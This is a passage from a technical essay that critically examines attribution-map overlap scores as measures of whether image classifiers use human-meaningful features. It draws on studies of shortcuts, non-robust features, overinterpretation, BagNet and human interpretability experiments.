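The pictures used for the measurement also have to contain the cue. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a classifier that learned to recognise sheep by a patch added to the training pictures and then mistook sheep without the patch for cows. Grad-CAM could not reveal the reason, because the test picture had no patch to highlight. Overlap scores are less exposed to this problem if the test and training photographs come from the same source, as in Bang and colleagues' experiments.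 But if only one photograph in a hundred contains the cue, it will hardly change the average score. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) proposes averaging the attribution separately for each kind of segment in the picture, and reports that the resulting tables revealed planted shortcuts found in only a small fraction of pictures.

### False alarms

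Maps can also highlight a cue that the classifier ignores. Adebayo and colleagues tested this on classifiers whose answers hardly changed when the tag was added. They compared each map with an ideal map that marked only the tag, using a measure of visual similarity that is near 0 for unrelated pictures and 1 for identical ones. On the hand X-rays, the plain gradient scored 0.65 for classifiers that relied on the tag and 0.56 for those that did not. On the dog photographs, the scores were 0.71 and 0.76, so the classifiers that ignored the tag appeared slightly more dependent on it than those that relied on it. Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, had already found that some widely used methods were more likely than others to credit features that mattered little.

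These errors also affect an overlap score. If a map highlights a tag outside the box, the score falls whether or not the classifier uses the tag. Averaging over thousands of pictures does not remove the error when the tag is in all of them.

Adebayo and colleagues were mainly interested in an examiner who does not know which shortcut to look for and has only pictures without it. On such pictures, they compared the maps of classifiers that relied on the tag with those of normal classifiers, and concluded that the maps would not reveal the problem. Their numbers support this less clearly, because the similarity for the plain gradient on the hand X-rays was 0.37, which they class as weak. So the maps did differ, but an examiner usually has no normal classifier for comparison and could not tell from a difference what was wrong. In contrast, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that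 some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown shortcuts.

They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Participants who saw SmoothGrad maps gave the shortcut-reliant classifier a median of 3, whether or not the researchers had told them about possible shortcuts. Participants who saw only the predictions gave it a median of 4. The maps made people more doubtful but did not lead them to reject the classifier.

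### Several photographs in one picture

Boxes are an imperfect test of attribution maps because a classifier may really be using what is outside the box. The two-by-two grid test described earlier reduces this problem by measuring how much of the attribution for a class falls on the one photograph of the four that shows that class. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) ran this test on two convolutional networks, using only photographs the networks had classified with at least 99% confidence.

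With pixel-level gradient-based maps, positive attribution was nearly as likely to fall outside the right photograph as inside it. Wang's standard models had similar chance-level scores with boxes. In the grid, however, the classifier is much less likely to be relying on the wrong region, since most of the evidence for "cat" has to come from the photograph of the cat. Rao and colleagues then blurred the Integrated Gradients maps without changing the classifier. On one network, VGG11, the heavily blurred maps scored higher than Grad-CAM. The raw maps had contained information about the right photograph that was hidden by noise. Noise in the map could also explain a chance-level score on an ordinary photograph.

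The other photographs in a grid can still affect the score for a class. If two show different breeds of dog, the fur in one may raise the score for the other. Rao and colleagues ruled this out by rebuilding the networks so that each output received information from only one of the four photographs. They also put photographs of the same class in two opposite corners to detect any method that simply highlights every object of that class.

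The plain gradient passed almost by definition, because an output has a slope of zero with respect to pixels that cannot affect it. Grad-CAM highlighted both photographs of the class, though only one could have influenced the output. It did so because its formula gives each learned pattern a single weight for the whole picture, so a pattern that affects the output in one corner is highlighted wherever it occurs. In an ordinary photograph of two cats, Grad-CAM could highlight a cat that contributed little to the output, and the score would then depend on which cat had a box.

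### When the score is the target of training

The classifiers so far were trained only to give the right labels, but training can also change the maps directly. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, altered ImageNet classifiers so that their maps changed drastically, while accuracy fell by only about 2 percentage points and the classifiers still seemed to rely on similar pixels. A good overlap score is therefore weak evidence if the developer had a reason to produce one.

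Other researchers reward better maps in the hope of getting better classifiers. Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, used human-drawn boxes for this. One version of their training objective was

loss = classification loss − λ · precision locality

where λ sets how much the map counts. They fine-tuned classifiers on two collections of everyday photographs, PASCAL VOC and COCO. On VOC, boxes for just 25 photographs, or 1% of the training set, raised precision locality by up to 23 percentage points, with a small loss in classification performance. Making the boxes up to 50% larger than they should be hardly affected the result. The objective does not require the map to fill the box, so the classifier is free to ignore the background inside it.

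Models with better maps usually classified somewhat less accurately. Rao and colleagues explain that the test photographs still contain the usual context, so a classifier that relies on it less loses some accuracy. To test whether behaviour improves when the background changes, they used a version of Waterbirds in which every training picture shows a waterbird on water or a landbird on land. In the test pictures, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds.

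| Training | Waterbirds on land | All test pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Without boxes | 43.4% | 68.7% |
| With boxes for 1% of pictures | 56.1% | 71.2% |

The classifier's behaviour improved along with its attribution maps. The gain on waterbirds on land is large compared with the variation between the four training runs, though the resulting accuracy is only slightly better than guessing between two classes. Rao and colleagues also reversed the task, training the classifier to name the background and rewarding attribution outside the box. Accuracy on the same difficult pictures rose from 56.6% to 62.8%, so the boxes could steer the classifier towards either the bird or its surroundings.

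These classifiers were B-cos networks, whose outputs can each be written as a sum of contributions from the pixels. Their maps show these contributions, so a change in the map is more likely to reflect a change in the computation than a change in a plain gradient is. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) argue in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* that ordinary maps are too unreliable to be a good training signal. They train for both stable maps and less reliance on shortcuts, and report 20% fewer misclassifications than with earlier methods. *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (2026) trains a second model to recognise the confounding factor, such as the background, and compares the main classifier's Grad-CAM map with that model's map instead of with a box. It penalises the main classifier when the two maps overlap.

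Dembinsky and colleagues, who used the plain gradient, got the less encouraging result described earlier, in which overlap rose a lot but accuracy rose only a little once the shortcut no longer predicted the label. Even those small gains may be overstated, because for each objective they selected the training strength that gave the highest accuracy on that same test. The improvement in the maps also depended partly on the method used to produce them. It carried over to SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, which are close relatives of the plain gradient, but much less to methods that hide parts of the picture and measure how the output changes.

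Dembinsky and colleagues retrained a ResNet-18 that had learned from pictures where a coloured patch predicted the garment 95% of the time. They used a combination of map-based objectives and altered training pictures. The retrained model was more accurate without the patch and relied more on the garment, and its maps highlighted the garment far more. But when they removed pixels in the order given by the maps, that order matched the pixels' effect on the output less well than it had before retraining. They suggest that the maps had shifted towards the garment more than the classifier had. The new overlap score overstated how much the classifier had improved.

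## Features inside the box that mean nothing to people

Many of the planted shortcuts lay outside the object, where a box can help expose them, but a box cannot expose a bad cue on the object itself. It records only where the object is, and whether a feature is meaningful depends on what the feature is. If all the apples in a dataset are red, as in the example from Bang and colleagues, a classifier can recognise them by colour alone. Its precision locality can be perfect because all of its evidence lies on the apple, yet the classifier fails on a green apple.

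A classifier can score perfectly on these measures while using a feature that people can't see. Suppose a grey photograph has 10,000 pixels inside the box, labelled alternately "white" and "black" like the squares of a chessboard. One linear classifier uses the average brightness of the whole box. Another uses the average brightness of the white squares minus that of the black squares. Neither uses a pixel outside the box, so both have a precision of 1. With Boundary-based Integrated Gradients, which gives no negative attributions for two-class linear classifiers, their recall and F1 are also 1. But if every white square is brightened by one step out of 256 and every black square is darkened by one step, the second classifier's output rises by two steps while the first's stays the same, and nobody looking at the photograph would notice a change.

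### Patterns too faint to see

Ilyas and colleagues define features of this second kind. They call a useful feature robust if it still predicts the label after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to the picture:

E[min_δ y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

Here f(x) is the value of the feature, y is the label (+1 or −1), δ is a small change to the pixels, and γ is a positive threshold. A useful feature that fails this condition is non-robust. The chessboard pattern would be non-robust no matter how well it predicted the label.

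To find out whether ordinary photographs contain features that mean nothing to people, researchers built a training set that looks mislabelled. They took a photograph of a dog, for example, picked a new class such as "cat", and changed the pixels very slightly until a standard classifier classified it as a cat. They labelled the altered picture "cat", although a person would still see a dog. They then trained a new classifier on these pictures alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels. They ran the experiment on CIFAR-10, which consists of tiny photographs in ten classes, and Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into a few broad ones.

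| Training pictures | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new class fixed for each old class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row gives the strongest evidence. If every dog in the training set is labeled "cat", the visible shape of a dog predicts "cat" perfectly, and a classifier that learned this rule would call every ordinary dog a cat. On CIFAR-10, the new classifier was right 43.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, so it must have learned the faint patterns even though it could have used visible ones. When the new class was random, the visible features were almost useless for predicting the label, though Ilyas and colleagues cite a follow-up by Gabriel Goh in which a little information leaked through.

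The experiment did not measure where the patterns were. The attack could change any pixel, and there is no reason why a useful faint pattern couldn't be in the dog's fur. If a classifier relied on one there, a faithful attribution map would highlight the fur, and anyone using an overlap score would count this as agreement with people. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as models rely on non-robust features, no explanation can be both faithful to the model and meaningful to people.

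Wang blames features of this kind for classifiers' vulnerability to invisible noise. That is often right, but vulnerability alone does not prove that a classifier relies on such features. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial pictures from which a new classifier could learn nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", because the attack exploits the classifier without adding or removing a feature of the data.

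Robustness does not make a feature meaningful either. Changes too small to see do not remove the redness of an apple, so adversarial training does not penalize a classifier for relying on it. Wang describes a robust classifier of handwritten digits that labelled three noisy versions of a picture of an anchor as 4, 6 and 9. Small changes to the images could not alter these labels. He concludes that robustness is probably not enough for feature alignment.

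### A few pixels that are enough

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, searched for the smallest set of pixels from which a classifier could still give a confident answer. Starting from the whole picture, they repeatedly masked the pixel whose removal lowered confidence least. On CIFAR-10, fewer than 5% of the pixels, or about 50 out of 1,024, were enough on average for 99% confidence. A ResNet18 that was right on 95.2% of whole pictures was right on 94.8% of pictures reduced to 5% of their pixels. Four people shown 100 such pictures were right only 19.2% of the time. Carter and colleagues also found examples of this behaviour in an adversarially robust network.

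Carter and colleagues call this "overinterpretation" and argue that the sparse pixels contain real statistical patterns. As evidence, they report that new ResNet18s trained only on the reduced pictures reached 95.0% accuracy on reduced test pictures, compared with 51.3% when the 5% of pixels were chosen at random. But the first network's predictions guided the choice of pixels, so the positions of the remaining pixels may reveal the label. Other networks, trained on whole pictures, correctly classified only 26% to 29% of the pictures reduced using one ResNet18. Carter and colleagues take this to mean that different networks rely on different patterns, but the same result would be expected if the pixel selection were tailored to one network.

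A classifier also does not necessarily use a set of pixels just because that set is sufficient for its prediction. A network may rely on 50 pixels when the rest of the picture is missing, but still use the dog's outline when given the whole picture.

Carter and colleagues do not report how many of these pixels lay on the object, which is what matters for an overlap score. On ImageNet, a network called Inception v3 needed an average of 9.1% of the picture for 90% confidence, and they report that these pixels were concentrated outside the object and along the picture's borders. For a pizza they lay mostly on the plate and the table, and for a traffic light they lay in the sky. An overlap score would penalise such a classifier, so the ImageNet result is evidence that the network relies on backgrounds rather than on meaningless patterns inside the box.

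Even the location of the sufficient sets is uncertain, because it depends on the search method. For ImageNet, Carter and colleagues used a faster procedure that masks many pixels at a time according to their gradients. On CIFAR-10, this procedure found sets near the edges of the pictures, while the slower one did not. A classifier can evidently have several sufficient sets in different places. The CIFAR-10 result is more relevant to the inside of the box, because the object usually fills much of these tiny pictures, but it also lacks a count.

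### Fingers, lettering and texture

Some features are easy to see and still a poor basis for the label. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built BagNet, a classifier that makes such features easy to find. It computes the evidence for each class separately in every small patch of the photograph and then averages over the patches, so each patch's contribution is known without an attribution method. The arrangement of the patches makes no difference, so a photograph of five loose wheels would give stronger evidence for a bicycle than a photograph of an actual bicycle. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, the correct class was among BagNet's top five answers for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs.

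BagNets often recognised a tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because people who catch one tend to hold it up for the camera. Tench is one of the ten classes in ImageNette, the dataset Wang used to measure locality. A tight box around the fish will usually include the fingers across its body, though perhaps not the rest of the hand. A classifier that relied on fingers would therefore get partial credit for relying on the fish.

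A mask that followed the fish's outline could leave out the fingers, but a mask doesn't help when the cue is part of the object. BagNets recognised book jackets mainly by the text on the cover, and confused them with T-shirts and websites that contained text. BagNet and VGG16, an ordinary network, both misclassified a photograph labelled "miniskirt", and BagNet's patches show that the answer "book jacket" came from prominent lettering. On a photograph of a real book, the same reliance on lettering would have produced a high overlap score.

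BagNets ignore the arrangement of the patches by design, but ordinary networks may ignore it too. Brendel and Bethge scrambled photographs in a way that kept the local textures but destroyed the overall shapes. VGG16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people find many of the scrambled pictures very hard to recognise.

Because of results like this one, people often say that convolutional networks rely more on texture than on shape. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) disputes this. Much of the earlier evidence came from pictures with conflicting cues, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. A classifier's answer to such a picture shows which cue wins, but not how much the classifier depends on each. A classifier that gave shape a weight of 51 and texture a weight of 49 could answer "cat" every time. Burgert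 and colleagues suppressed shape, texture and colour separately and measured the effect on both people and networks. They found that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, and that newer architectures and training methods reduce this reliance considerably.

So "texture instead of shape" oversimplifies what these networks have learned. Overlap scores still don't show which features a network relies on, because the curve of an ear, the outline of the whole cat and the texture of its fur are all in the same box.

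### Whether a low score is still a warning

Wang can reasonably reply to all of these cases that he intends feature alignment as a warning, which can be useful even if it misses some problems. On this view, although a high score proves little, a low score shows that the classifier relies on something other than the object.

A low score is a useful warning only if low scores are more common among classifiers with bad features than among sound ones. Suppose a developer tests 100 classifiers, 20 of which rely on a shortcut outside the object. If 18 of those 20 and 8 of the other 80 score low, then 18 of the 26 warnings, or 69%, are correct, compared with the 20% of all the classifiers that rely on a shortcut.

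A low score is a less reliable warning when classifiers make legitimate use of context. Suppose the photographs show boats, and 40 of the 80 sound classifiers use the water in the way people do. If all 40 get low scores, along with 4 of the other 40, only 18 of the 62 warnings (29%) are correct. The developer could identify some of the false warnings by examining the flagged photographs, seeing that the attribution fell on water, and deciding whether that is acceptable.

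Noisy maps make the warnings even less reliable. If noise gives 90% of the classifiers in each group low scores, 18 of 90 warnings are correct, or 20%, the same as picking classifiers at random. These numbers are invented, but the last case resembles Wang's results with the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, which hardly separated trained classifiers from a random network.

Wang blames the classifiers rather than the maps for these scores. The relabelling experiment makes this more plausible, because a faithful map of a classifier that relies on faint patterns should look strange to people. Carter and colleagues warn that methods designed to produce sensible-looking explanations may hide such patterns. But faint patterns can lie on the object as easily as off it, so a classifier's reliance on them isn't enough to explain a low overlap score. The maps could also be at fault, since the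 BlockMNIST networks described earlier relied on the right digit while their gradients were in the wrong place.

The reply therefore holds when a classifier scores clearly lower than a suitable control model, as happened with the coloured squares on MNIST. A score near chance does not support it if the method gives nearly every standard classifier such a score. No threshold will flag a classifier that recognises apples by their colour.

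### Smaller regions and altered cues

Dividing the object into parts can show more about what a model uses inside the box. Bang and colleagues did this with faces to compare their smile classifiers, and they point out that a developer whose users may be wearing masks could pick a classifier that relies less on the mouth. But parts are still locations, so a map that highlights the mouth does not show whether the classifier uses the curve of the lips or the colour of lipstick.

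Muzellec, Alghetaa and colleagues (2025), in *MAPS*, tested whether an object's outline captures what people use to recognise it. Participants saw a picture for a tenth of a second and then chose which of two objects it had shown. When they saw only the object, without its background, they were right 93% of the time, but which pictures they found easy or hard correlated at only 0.38 with the results for whole pictures. Masks based on the regions that had helped people in earlier trials gave a lower accuracy, 83%, but a higher correlation, 0.56. So people can recognise an object from its outline and contents alone, even if they don't normally do it that way. However, the second kind of mask could show 80% of the pixels, so it may have matched normal viewing better partly because it left more of the background in view.

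Muzellec and colleagues propose showing people only the pixels that a classifier's attribution map ranks highest, then checking whether the same pictures remain easy or hard. This tests whether the classifier's important regions are useful to people. It would not detect that the apple classifier uses only the red, because a person shown the same patch of apple can also use the stalk and the shine.

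Altering one cue while keeping the object in place does address that case. A researcher could recolour the apples inside their masks and compare the classifier's loss of accuracy with people's:

excess reliance = (loss of accuracy for the classifier) − (loss of accuracy for people)

If recolouring lowers the classifier's accuracy by 50 percentage points and people's by 5, the classifier depends far more on colour than people do. Smoothing away fine detail inside the mask would test for reliance on patterns too fine for people to notice, and shuffling small pieces of the object would test for reliance on its overall shape. Burgert and colleagues applied the same principle to whole pictures and found that models for medical images relied more on colour, while models for satellite and aerial images relied more on texture.

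Unlike overlap scores, these tests require the researcher to choose the cues beforehand. A classifier may also fail on an altered picture because the picture is unlike anything in its training set. Testing people on the same pictures shows whether the alteration has destroyed the information they need, but it does not rule out this other cause of failure.

### Asking people to predict a feature

Researchers can also ask people whether they understand what a model has learned. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) did this for six vision transformers in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. Two had learned from labelled images. The other four were foundation models, which learn from very large collections without such labels and can then be used for many purposes. DINOv2 and DINOv3 were trained on images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP were trained on images with text.

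"Feature" here means a pattern the model has learned, not a pixel. Single units in a network often respond to several unrelated things, so Colin and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. For most of the models, the dictionary had 7,680 features. They picked 559 photographs and tested the three features that mattered most to each model's prediction on each photograph.

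Participants saw a synthetic image and nine photographs that all strongly activated the feature, along with heatmaps showing where it was active in the photographs. In one task, they clicked where they thought the feature would be active in a new photograph. In the other, they described the feature in words. The analysis covers 13,400 responses from 377 people who passed the quality checks.

In the table, "pointing" is the score for the clicks, from 0 to 100. "Plausibility" measures how well descriptions fit the pictures that activate the feature. Unrelated descriptions score about 0.19. "Agreement" measures how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were.

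| Model | Pointing | Plausibility | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, supervised | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 |
| ViT-B, supervised | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 |

All four foundation models scored lower on every measure than ViT-B, the supervised model of the same size. The smaller ViT-S also scored higher than all four, though it led CLIP by only 0.6 points in pointing. People were most confident about their descriptions of DINOv2's features, which had the lowest scores for pointing and agreement, so confidence is a poor measure of how well people understand a feature.

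*Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, by Colin, Oliver and Serre, reports the pointing task separately, with 228 participants. The scores are almost identical and the test statistic is the same, so this is very probably the same data rather than a replication. The paper lists ImageNet accuracies of 84% for DINOv2 and 78.9% for ViT-B, so the more accurate of these two models had the less understandable features.

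The models whose important regions best matched people's did not have noticeably more understandable features, which is the study's most relevant result for overlap scores. The rank correlation with pointing was 0.14. Colin and colleagues conclude that a model can attend to the same regions as people "yet still encode what it sees there in features humans cannot make sense of". With six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. But it gives no support to the idea that a model that attends to the same regions as people must also use features they understand.

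Colin and colleagues did find a strong correlation with something they call "locality", but they do not mean Wang's score. For a heatmap x with n pixels, their measure is

H = (√n − ‖x‖₁ / ‖x‖₂) / (√n − 1)

where ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values and ‖x‖₂ is the square root of the sum of squares. H is 0 if the feature is equally active everywhere and 1 if it is active at a single pixel. It does not involve a box. A heatmap concentrated on one pixel of the couch would have an H of 1 and a precision locality of 0. A heatmap spread evenly over a box that covers half of the picture would have a precision locality of 1 and an H of only about 0.29. The correlation of H with pointing was 0.91, so people found it easier to predict features that were active in a small area.

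The pointing task has its own problem with chance. The score is 50 if a click lands on a pixel of average activity, and Colin and colleagues treat this as the chance level. If p is the share of pixels with below-average activity, however, a click at a random position scores

75 − 50p

on average. This is 50 only if p is one half. If 70% of the pixels are below average, it is 40. Concentrated heatmaps usually have a larger p, so the scores probably understate how far above chance people were on the models with the most concentrated features.

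The task also relies on an attribution method, because it treats the method's heatmap as the feature's true location. Colin and colleagues rescored the clicks with heatmaps from a different method and got broadly the same ranking of models, so the ranking is less likely to depend on the choice of method.

People can understand a feature without agreeing that it is a good one. They could easily learn to point at fingers in front of a green background, and their descriptions would be similar. The feature would therefore do well on both tasks, even though fingers are a bad reason to call a fish a tench. To measure feature alignment, researchers would also have to ask participants whether they would use the pattern they just described to choose the label.
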